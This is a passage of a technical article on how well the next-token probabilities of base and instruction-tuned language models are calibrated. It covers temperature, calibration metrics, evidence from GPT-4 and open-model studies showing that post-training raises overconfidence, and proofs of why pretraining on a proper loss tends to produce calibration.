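# Calibration of next-token probabilities in base and instruction-tuned language models, and what it means for a model that randomizes by sampling

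## What is a next-token probability, and what does it mean for one to be calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. It generates text by picking one token according to those probabilities, appending it, and repeating the process with the longer text. The probability of a whole sentence is therefore the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end.

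Calibration comes from statistics and forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. People want something similar from language models for two purposes. Some want to read a probability as confidence, so that answers with probability 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Others want the model to behave randomly in a controlled way, for example to toss a fair coin or to play a game in which a predictable player loses. Unless the model has a tool that supplies random numbers, its only source of randomness is the sampling of each token, and its next-token probabilities set the odds.

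Most calibration research concerns confidence. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the training that made GPT-4 an assistant also made its confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found the same pattern in six open-weight models. The literature also uses "calibration" for a separate question, whether a model can simulate a fair coin toss.

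### From scores to a token

For each token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, known as a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the ones training produced. The user or developer can adjust $T$ after training without changing the model.

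*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that temperature can be applied without the scores, by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. If a model gives "heads" 0.8 and "tails" 0.2, the odds are 4 to 1. At $T = 0.5$ the odds become 16 to 1, and heads gets 0.94. At $T = 2$ they become 2 to 1, and heads gets 0.67. Temperature never changes which token is most likely. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to that token, and as $T$ grows, the probabilities approach an even spread over the vocabulary. Two options with equal probabilities stay equal at every temperature, while an unequal pair becomes more even as $T$ rises but never reaches 50/50. Well before the pair gets close to even, a lot of the probability has moved to tokens that make no sense in the context.

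As Beckers (2025) explains in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, the model calculates the probabilities deterministically, and chance enters only afterwards, when a token is drawn. A sampling routine takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, adds up the tokens' probabilities in a fixed order, and returns the first token at which the total exceeds the number. If heads has probability 0.8 and is listed first, the number 0.37 gives heads and 0.83 gives tails. Over a million draws, a token with probability 0.01 should come up about 10,000 times.

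The generator is a deterministic function that starts from a seed value and produces numbers that pass for random. The technical appendix of *Reinforced Graph of Thoughts* (2026), a work on prompting methods, lists the common defaults as the Mersenne Twister in Python, PCG in NumPy, and Philox in PyTorch on graphics processors. None of these has flaws large enough to explain a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. If a model's coin is biased, the bias comes from the probabilities or from the decoding settings, which are the rules a developer applies to the probabilities before the draw. *FLIPS* (2026), a method for identifying models by the random sequences they write, also relies on the model giving both tokens of a pair nearly equal probability for the sampler's output to be unbiased.

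Some decoding settings besides temperature cut off the unlikely end of the distribution. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. Nucleus sampling can remove an option from a random choice. If the threshold is 0.9 and one of two options has probability 0.92, the other, at 0.08, is never sampled.

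At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token instead of sampling. Hosted models still give varying answers at that setting. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this to rounding and changing batch sizes. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order depends on how many requests a server processes in a batch, which varies with how busy the server is. The scores shift slightly as a result, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Nobody controls the odds of that change, so it is no use for randomizing.

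### Base models and post-training

A base model is one that has had only pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. At each position, training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, class this as distribution estimation, in which the model ideally ends up with exactly the probabilities of the source that generated the text.

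*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the process in unusual detail for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which released the data and intermediate versions along with the final models. Olmo 3 Base trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then on 100 billion tokens of code, mathematics and question-answering material in "midtraining", and then on 50 or 100 billion more, depending on the model's size, so that it could handle longer text. The midtraining mix deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. "Base" is therefore a slightly loose term for recent models, some of which have already trained on a good deal of assistant-like text.

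Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, and it turns the base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which continues next-token training on example prompts paired with good responses. Later methods reward answers instead of training the model to imitate text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a fixed rule, such as a program that checks the answer to a sum. *OLMo-Detect*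 (2026), a benchmark for detecting what a model trained on, calls this rule a deterministic verifier.

A single model can go through most of these stages. Olmo 3 Instruct had SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy such training uses, it had two rounds of SFT, the first on long reasoning traces, because that improved its mathematics and code without making its answers longer. Models that have been through any kind of post-training are usually called "instruction-tuned", so the label doesn't identify which stages could have changed a model's probabilities.

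### Measuring the gap

The standard definitions come from work on image and document classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) calls a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$, its predictions with confidence $p$ are correct with probability $p$. Out of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, 80 should be right.

With a finite number of answers, researchers cannot check every value of $p$, so they sort the answers by confidence into bins, for instance ten bins each 0.1 wide. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against the average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the model is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many answers fall into each bin, so a large gap may come from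 only a few answers.

Expected calibration error (ECE) puts the diagram into one number by weighting each bin's gap by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. It gets 45 of the first group right, an accuracy of 0.75, and 22 of the second, an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

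Calibration in language models is usually tested on multiple-choice questions, because a single token is the whole answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 disciplines. They ended the prompt with "Answer:" and recorded the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. The ECE was 0.07 for the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 0.17 for the instruction-tuned version in its normal chat format, so 0.11 is a middling figure. They counted the confidence in all four options, whereas Guo and colleagues counted only the confidence in the top answer, so ECE values computed in these two ways are not comparable.

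A model can also have a low ECE without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. If it gave 0.25 to every option of every MMLU question, its ECE over all options would be zero, because exactly one option in four is correct. Averaging within a bin can likewise hide errors, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others.

ECE needs right and wrong answers. When the target is itself a set of odds, as with a coin toss, a more natural measure is the total variation distance between two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

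$$\text{TV}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If the prompt calls for a fair coin and the model gives heads 0.8 and tails 0.2, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. In 100 tosses, about 80 would come up heads, and 30 of those would have to be tails instead to give an even split. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap.

Entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures in bits how uncertain a draw is, regardless of the target. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the 80/20 coin has 0.72, and a coin that always lands heads has 0. Sharpening, meaning any shift of probability towards the options that were already most likely, lowers entropy, and the simplest way to produce it is a temperature below 1. Entropy doesn't depend on which option is favored. If the prompt calls for 80% heads and the model gives 80% tails, the two distributions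 have the same entropy, but the total variation distance between them is 0.6.

### Three properties under one name

A model is calibrated to truth if the answers to which it gives probability $p$ are correct in a fraction $p$ of cases. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia, with the options A. Sydney, B. Canberra, C. Melbourne and D. Perth, and the model gives B a probability of 0.7. B is correct, but this one question can't show whether 0.7 was the right probability. To test that, we check whether the model is correct about 70% of the time over all the questions on which its top answer got about 0.7. The result depends on which questions those are, so Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, define calibration with respect to a particular distribution of questions, such as a trivia set or a set of school mathematics problems. For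 free-form answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" split the probability of the same reply, they sample many replies, group them by meaning, and treat the share of the largest group as the model's confidence.

A model is calibrated to text if the continuations it gives probability $p$ follow in a fraction $p$ of cases in the kind of text it was trained on. For a prompt such as "The banana on the table was", this means matching what people write, which can differ from what is true. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models leaned towards describing bananas as green, presumably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. A model could therefore match the text perfectly and still mislead someone who wanted to know the color of bananas.

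Fidelity to a stated distribution means that the model's probabilities over the options equal the odds that the prompt states or implies. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as one in which Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles, and the model has to supply the color of the marble he takes out. Red should get 99/197, or about 50.3%, but OpenAI's GPT-4o gave it 99.7%. If the rest went to blue, the total variation distance from the correct distribution is 0.49, and the entropy is about 0.03 bits instead of almost 1. Lovering and colleagues call this a failure of calibration, and *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) also uses "calibration" to mean the match between a model's probabilities and an intended distribution. Mattei and Loureiro,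 however, list only next-token calibration and calibration on question answering as the notions that apply to language models, so "well calibrated" can mean quite different things in different papers.

The right probability for a token depends on the model's task. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an example adapted from Wagner and Abend. A model that reproduces text may give heads a probability above 0.6, because heads appears more often than that in its training data. A model that has to guess the outcome is right most often if it always says heads, which means giving heads a probability of 1. A model that has to simulate the coin should give heads a probability of 0.6.

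Calibration to truth and calibration to text are also averages over many prompts, so a model can satisfy either and still be badly off on a particular prompt, such as a request to flip a fair coin. Fidelity to a stated distribution concerns a single prompt. It can be checked without sampling, by comparing the model's probabilities for the options with the odds stated in the prompt.

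## What did the GPT-4 report find, and do newer models show the same?

The best-known evidence that post-training damages calibration is a pair of diagrams in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report. Researchers at Anthropic had seen signs of the same thing a year earlier, and later studies of open models have mostly found the same. The developers of closed models have published almost nothing on this since GPT-4.

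### Anthropic's models in 2022

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They tested the models on MMLU, all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench (a large shared collection of language-model tests) and three smaller sets. Each prompt labeled the answer options with letters.

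In that format the largest models were well calibrated on all of these sets, including LogiQA, which was difficult for the models, and TruthfulQA, whose questions play on common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size in almost every case, and also improved when five solved examples preceded the question. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation, so a model could do badly on a task and still give its answers about the right probabilities.

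Even a base model's calibration depends on how the question is asked. The model had to see the options before choosing, because otherwise different wordings would split the probability of a single answer. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and twenty solved examples did not fix this. When the researchers showed one proposed answer and asked whether it was true or false, the largest model was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

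Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they called a quick experiment on an assistant that Anthropic had trained with RLHF from the same base models. Its calibration looked very poor on three evaluations. This did not surprise them, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 corrected most of the miscalibration on all three, which suggests that the assistant's probabilities still carried information about which answers were doubtful. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

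### The GPT-4 diagrams

The GPT-4 report includes reliability diagrams for the base model and the post-trained model on the same subset of MMLU. OpenAI plotted the probabilities of all four options, A to D, not only that of the top answer. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's points lie clearly further from it. OpenAI described the loss of calibration as significant.

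The report also compares the two versions on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams written for people. The base model averaged 73.7% and the model after RLHF 74.0%. Since post-training barely changed how often GPT-4 chose the right answer, the difference between the calibration diagrams probably comes from a change in the probabilities rather than a loss of knowledge. For example, if a model keeps answering 74% of questions correctly while its average confidence in its top answer rises from 74% to 90%, a 16-point gap opens between confidence and accuracy. This inference is uncertain because the exams and the MMLU subset contain different questions, and OpenAI did not publish both accuracy and calibration for the same set.

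OpenAI did not specify how many MMLU questions it used, which subjects they covered, how it worded the prompts, or whether the post-trained model received them in a chat format. It also withheld the model's size and training details, so nobody outside the company can tell which step of post-training made calibration worse. The diagrams show that one company's post-training of one model reduced calibration on one kind of question. Testing whether this generalizes requires models whose base versions are public.

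GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on medical exam questions in a result from the same year. This seems to conflict with the finding above, but both models had been through post-training. A newer, more capable assistant can be better calibrated than an older one while each is worse calibrated than its own base model. Open models show this pattern. On MMLU, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B has a lower calibration error than the instruction-tuned 8B, and each has a higher error than its own base model.

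*Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) compares several ways of getting a confidence score out of assistants such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, including asking the model to state a probability in words. For both models, the stated probabilities were substantially better calibrated than the models' own probabilities, even after the researchers adjusted the models' own probabilities with a temperature. This is what we would expect if post-training had distorted those probabilities, but it isn't proof without the base models for comparison.

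### Six open models on MMLU

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran the comparison that OpenAI's report leaves incomplete. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3. They also separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, the fixed layout in which instruction-tuned models normally receive their input, with markers that show which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Earlier studies had changed both together, so any loss of calibration might have come from the training or from the layout.

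To find out, they tested each model's base version with a plain prompt, its instruction-tuned version with the same prompt, and the instruction-tuned version with its chat template. The table gives the ECE of the letter probabilities in all three conditions, and the accuracy in the first and third.

| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned with template |
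|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4% | 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5% | 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0% | 74.5% |

All six models were less well calibrated in both tuned conditions. On average, the training added 13.1 percentage points to the ECE and the chat template added another 2.7. Unlike GPT-4 on its exams, these models also became more accurate, by 3.7 points with the training and another 1.1 with the template, but their confidence rose much more than their accuracy.

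Without Gemma 3 4B, the average effect of training falls from 13.1 points to about 9.3. The chat template makes almost no difference for Qwen3 4B but accounts for about half of the total increase for the two Llama models. Training is therefore the main cause on average and for the Qwen and Gemma models, but not really for Llama. The prompts with and without the template also differ slightly in wording, so some of the template's effect may come from the wording.

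Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they computed these ECE values from the probabilities of all four options, as OpenAI did for GPT-4, but their numbers fit a calculation on the top answer only. They report a Brier score of 0.416 for the tuned Gemma 3 4B, which is right 58% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with that accuracy could not score above 0.36 if all four options counted.

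If the ECE values describe the top answer, they can be compared with the error rate, because a model that gives its top answer a probability of 1 on every question has an ECE equal to its error rate. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B gets 41.9% of the questions wrong and has an ECE of 0.421. The figures are 25.5% and 0.245 for Gemma 3 27B, and 27.0% and 0.242 for Qwen3 4B. These three models are close to as overconfident as their accuracy allows, putting nearly all the probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The Llama models have ECEs only a little over half their error rates, and their confidence still distinguishes some of the questions they get wrong.

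The base version of Gemma 3 27B has an ECE of 0.103, higher than the 0.080 of the tuned Llama 3.1 70B with a plain prompt. Base models have lower calibration error than their own tuned versions, but not always lower than tuned models from other families.

### Asking for confidence instead

An instruction-tuned model may be better at describing its confidence than at expressing it through the probabilities it gives the letters A to D. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore also showed each model the four answers one at a time and measured its confidence in each in three ways. In the first, they asked whether the answer was correct and took the probability of the token "true", a measure known as P(True). In the second, they asked for a percentage. In the third, they asked for a phrase on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high" and converted it into a number.

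The tuned models were worse calibrated than their base versions for all six pairs and all three methods, with or without the template. For Gemma 3 4B, the ECE of P(True) rose from 0.021 to 0.655. Percentages were poorly calibrated even for base models, with an ECE between 0.17 and 0.52.

This seems to contradict *Just Ask for Calibration*, which found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were the better ones, but the two tests differ. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made the models rate every option, including the three wrong ones, so a model that rates everything highly does very badly, and theirs did rate everything highly. The four confidences for one question should add up to 100%, since only one option is correct, but with the answer in the assistant's part of the chat they added up to between roughly 198% and 315%, depending on the method. A test that covers only the answer the model chose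 would miss most of that excess. The excess is the more relevant failure for someone who wants odds over a set of options.

The same experiments found that a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. The researchers presented the same answer either as the assistant's own reply or as part of the user's message, then asked the model for its confidence. Confidence in the assistant's version was higher by an average of 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Calibration was also worse for the assistant's version, by 9.8 to 26.1 points of ECE. The researchers call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with the user, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

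Kadavath and colleagues noticed in 2022 that models tended to rate their own samples as more plausible. They could only speculate about it, because base models have no explicit marker separating text they wrote from text someone supplied. A chat template adds that marker. Putting the answer in the user's message when asking for confidence made several tuned models about as well calibrated as their base versions, and sometimes better, without new training.

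The experiments don't establish that ownership bias also explains the effect of the template on the letter probabilities. The bias appears only when a model judges an existing answer, and in the letter test the model had not yet given an answer.

### Answers in the model's own words

Most use of language models doesn't involve lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the pattern holds when models write freely, on a much larger scale of over 650 evaluations. The models came from families including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, and ranged from half a billion to 72 billion parameters.

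They used four sets of open questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for earlier OpenAI models). Each prompt began with five solved examples, with answers written as a word or short phrase, a full sentence, or a chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 responses at temperature 1. They took the share of responses with the most common meaning as the model's confidence, and counted the model as correct if that answer was right. They measured the error with SmoothECE, a variant of ECE that smooths over confidence values instead of sorting them into bins. Because the responses are sampled at temperature 1, the test measures the odds of the model's own draws, grouped by meaning.

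Base models that answered with a phrase or a sentence were nearly all well calibrated on all four sets, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no relation between a base model's accuracy and its calibration error, but Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size. The difference may come from the tests. In the lettered format, a small model has to handle the layout as well as the question, and trouble with the layout would appear as miscalibration. Nakkiran and colleagues had predicted their result from a theory of pretraining, and they did not expect the theory to guarantee calibration in models trained on rewards.

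The instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. The paper's abstract describes a systematic break, but its discussion of the diagrams reports miscalibration in many settings rather than all of them. In a comparison of three versions of one Mistral model, calibration depended heavily on the type of post-training. The version trained only on example answers stayed fairly close to the base model, while the one that had also been through DPO did not.

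With chain of thought, the base models were miscalibrated too, but in the opposite direction. They were underconfident on the two mathematics sets, although they were calibrated on the same mathematics when they had to answer immediately. If 20 of 50 chains of reasoning end in the same answer and the other 30 scatter over many wrong ones, the confidence is 0.4, yet on GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right.

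Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder competition problems, so post-training does not always produce overconfidence. Overconfidence after post-training is a strong pattern for direct answers to factual questions, which the GPT-4 diagrams also tested. On mathematics with written reasoning, the direction of the error depends on how hard the problems are for the model.

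### Is the damage universal?

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) describes poor calibration after training on human preferences as a universal issue. The evidence from the open pairs suggests this is close to right for RLHF and DPO, but how much calibration worsens varies widely. On the same questions and with the same method, the ECE rises by 0.05 in the Llama 3.1 70B pair and by 0.36 in the Gemma 3 4B pair.

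Further training can also repair the damage. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct further in three separate ways on the same data. This model is the same size and family as one of the models badly affected on MMLU, and its developers finish its training with reinforcement learning. The data covered seven benchmarks and included questions that asked the model to evaluate its own answers. The version given more SFT reached an average ECE of 0.034. For GSM8K and TriviaQA, its training examples were the model's own answers that the researchers had verified as correct.

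This result shows that an instruction-tuned model can be well calibrated if it is trained for calibration, which most developers don't seem to do. It does not show that ordinary SFT would have the same effect, because the extra training included practice at judging answers on the same benchmarks used for testing. Its ECE also can't be compared with the 0.242 for Qwen3 4B on MMLU as a before-and-after figure, because the tasks are different.

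### Closed models since GPT-4

Repeating OpenAI's before-and-after test on another model requires its base version, which the companies behind the leading closed models don't normally release, so only they can run the test on those models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the technical reports and model cards of nine model families for any measure of calibration. Three were closed (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash), and the other six were open-weight, including Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3. All nine report dozens of benchmark results, but none reports calibration. The researchers name the GPT-4 report as a notable earlier exception that later releases did not follow.

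They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. A before-and-after comparison for a closed frontier model since GPT-4 may therefore exist, but none seems to be widely known. The Qwen3 report omits calibration, but outsiders can measure it because the model is open, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did. They can't make the same comparison for GPT-5.5 because they don't have access to its base model.

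Outsiders can test finished closed models, and those tests find plenty of overconfidence. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), which studies passing questions from cheaper models to more expensive ones, reports that GPT-4o Mini returned an uncorrected confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and the larger GPT-4o on 22.7%. After a correction fitted to data, GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on any of the benchmarks, so its raw confidence carried usable information, much as Kadavath and colleagues had found for their RLHF assistant.

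The data company Scale measured stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, by asking each model for a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its answer. OpenAI's reasoning models had calibration errors of 83% for o1, 80% for o3-mini, 57% for o4-mini and 34% for o3. Scale also calculated the error that random confidence numbers would produce, which was between 36% and 45% for these models. Only o3 did no worse than random numbers, and it was not significantly better. The questions are so hard that a model which claims to be sure will nearly always be wrong, so we can't infer much from these errors about how the same models would do on easier questions.

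Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.2's confidence depends on who appears to be speaking, and found a milder form of the bias they saw in open models. When the answer appeared in the assistant's part of the chat, GPT-5.2's confidence was 7.6 points higher measured with P(True), 11.2 points higher with percentages and 22.2 points higher with phrases. They caution that overconfidence may not be equally strong in every closed model, since developers use different post-training recipes.

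None of these three tests measured how well calibrated the models were before post-training. GPT-4o's certainty on MMLU could come from a base model that was already very confident, though the pairs of open base and instruction-tuned models make that unlikely. For closed models, the GPT-4 diagrams remain the only direct evidence that post-training worsened calibration, and they concern a model from 2023.

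## Why does pretraining on text produce calibrated probabilities?

Calibration in base models is a by-product of pretraining, which only minimizes cross-entropy loss. If a model's probabilities were systematically wrong, a simple change to them would lower the loss, and long training should already have made that change.

### The loss is lowest at the true frequencies

Suppose people continue a certain sentence with "tea" 60% of the time and with "coffee" 40% of the time. The model gives "tea" the probability $q$ and "coffee" the rest. Its expected loss, in natural logarithms, is

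$$L(q) = -0.6\ln q - 0.4\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of the expected loss, $-0.6/q + 0.4/(1-q)$, is zero only at $q = 0.6$, where the loss is 0.673. The loss rises to 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, because the model then gives almost no probability to a word that follows 40% of the time. Cross-entropy is a proper loss, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probabilities.

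The same holds for any number of tokens. As *Know When You're Wrong* sets out, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$L = H(p) + D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \hat p)$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the text and $\hat p$ the model's. The first term is the entropy of the text, which training cannot change. The second, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's and is zero only if the two are identical. In the tea example it is the difference of 0.023 between the two losses. Kalai and Vempala (2024) add in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a model with the lowest possible loss when predicting one token at a time also has the lowest possible loss on whole documents, because the logarithm of a document's probability is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities.

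That argument describes a perfect model, but Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) object in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that developers only approximately minimize the loss, and only over a limited family of models that is unlikely to contain the true probabilities. Most long passages also occur only once in the training text, so the model can't learn next-token probabilities by counting what followed each passage. Yet the small base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were well calibrated on trivia, even though a model with fewer than a billion parameters can hardly have matched the distribution of all text.

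### Easy gains

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give an argument that also covers imperfect models. Pick a set $A$ of outputs that the model favors. Let $a$ be the total probability that the model gives to $A$, and $b$ the share of real text that falls in $A$. Multiply the model's probability for every output in $A$ by the same factor $s$ and leave the other outputs alone. The total is now $1 - a + sa$, so divide everything by that to make the probabilities add up to 1 again. The loss becomes

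$$L(s) = L(1) - b\ln s + \ln(1 - a + sa)$$

The middle term comes from the outputs in $A$, whose probabilities were multiplied by $s$ and which make up a share $b$ of the text. The last term comes from the division, which affects every output. The slope is

$$\frac{dL}{ds} = -\frac{b}{s} + \frac{a}{1-a+sa}, \qquad \text{which at } s=1 \text{ is } a - b$$

At $s = 1$ the model is unchanged from training, and the slope of the loss equals the model's probability of $A$ minus the true probability of $A$. If the model gives $A$ a probability of 0.7 and the true probability is 0.6, the slope is 0.1, so lowering $s$ a little lowers the loss. The loss keeps falling until $s$ reaches the ratio of the true odds to the model's odds, which is 1.5/2.33, or about 0.64. Then $A$ has 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.45 before the division and the total is 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.75, so $A$ ends up with its true probability, 0.45/0.75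 = 0.6. The loss there is 0.023 lower than at $s = 1$.

Rescaling by one number was enough to do this, without the model learning anything new about any single output. If a network is flexible enough to rescale its outputs this way itself, and training has reached a point where no small change lowers the loss, the gap should be close to zero.

This is a weak form of calibration because Kalai and colleagues take $A$ to be the outputs whose probability exceeds one threshold, whereas ECE covers every level of confidence. A model that gives every output the same probability puts nothing above their threshold, so its gap is zero even though it has learned nothing about language. The gap is easy to estimate, though, by comparing how often the model assigns a probability above the threshold to samples of real text and to its own samples.

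Błasiok and colleagues had made the general version of this argument two years earlier. They required that no simple adjustment of the finished predictions can lower the loss by much, a condition they call local optimality, instead of requiring the loss to be as low as possible. They proved that a predictor meeting this condition is close to calibrated, and that a predictor close to calibrated is close to locally optimal.

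*Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) quantifies how much correcting miscalibration lowers the loss for predictors of yes-or-no events. If a predictor gives 0.7 to events that happen 60% of the time, subtracting 0.1 from those predictions lowers their average squared error by 0.01, the square of the gap. A small network can make this correction, and the original network followed by the correcting one is itself a slightly larger network. So if a network is badly miscalibrated, a slightly larger one can reach a clearly lower loss. Once extra size stops lowering the loss much, bad miscalibration is no longer possible.

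Training practice also matters, and it may explain why image classifiers are often overconfident when base language models are not. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that language model developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop before it starts to rise. Developers of image classifiers care about accuracy and often keep training while the held-out loss rises. Both use a proper loss, but only the language models end up with a low loss on new data.

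### Answers of several tokens

The answer to a lettered multiple-choice question is one token, so the rescaling argument applies directly. For free-form answers, the confidence is the probability of the most likely group of replies with the same meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues consider a family of adjustments for this case, each defined by a rule $\tau$ that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every level of confidence. When the model's confidence on a question is $c$, the adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply in the top group by $e^{\tau(c)}$ and rescales the total to 1. For example, one rule lowers the probability of the top group on all questions with a confidence of 0.7 and leaves the probabilities on other questions unchanged.

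Their theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment in this family lowers its loss on those questions. The calculation with 0.7 and 0.6 shows why some adjustment always lowers a miscalibrated model's loss, since $s = 0.64$ is the same adjustment as $\tau = -0.44$. For the converse, the loss has a single valley as a function of $\tau$, so if its slope is zero at $\tau = 0$, larger adjustments don't lower it either. They also prove an approximate version, in which a model is nearly calibrated if and only if these adjustments can barely lower its loss.

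This holds for any model and any way of grouping replies. We still need a reason to think that pretraining removes these gains. Removing them is harder for a language model than for a classifier, which can lower its confidence in an answer in one step. A language model can only change the probabilities of its next token, and the same answer can begin with different tokens, as in "Canberra" and "It's Canberra".

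Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "Canberra" as its first token with probability 0.35, "Sydney" with 0.15 and "It's" with 0.5. After "It's", it continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" otherwise, so its confidence in Canberra is 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.7. If answers at this level of confidence are right only 60% of the time, the model should multiply the probability of every Canberra reply by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1. This multiplies the probability of "Canberra" as the first token by 0.64, "Sydney" by 1 and "It's" by 0.75, because 70% of the replies that start with "It's" are Canberra replies. After rescaling, the three first tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The probability of "Canberra" after "It's" falls from 0.7 to 0.6 in the same way, so the total for Canberra is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

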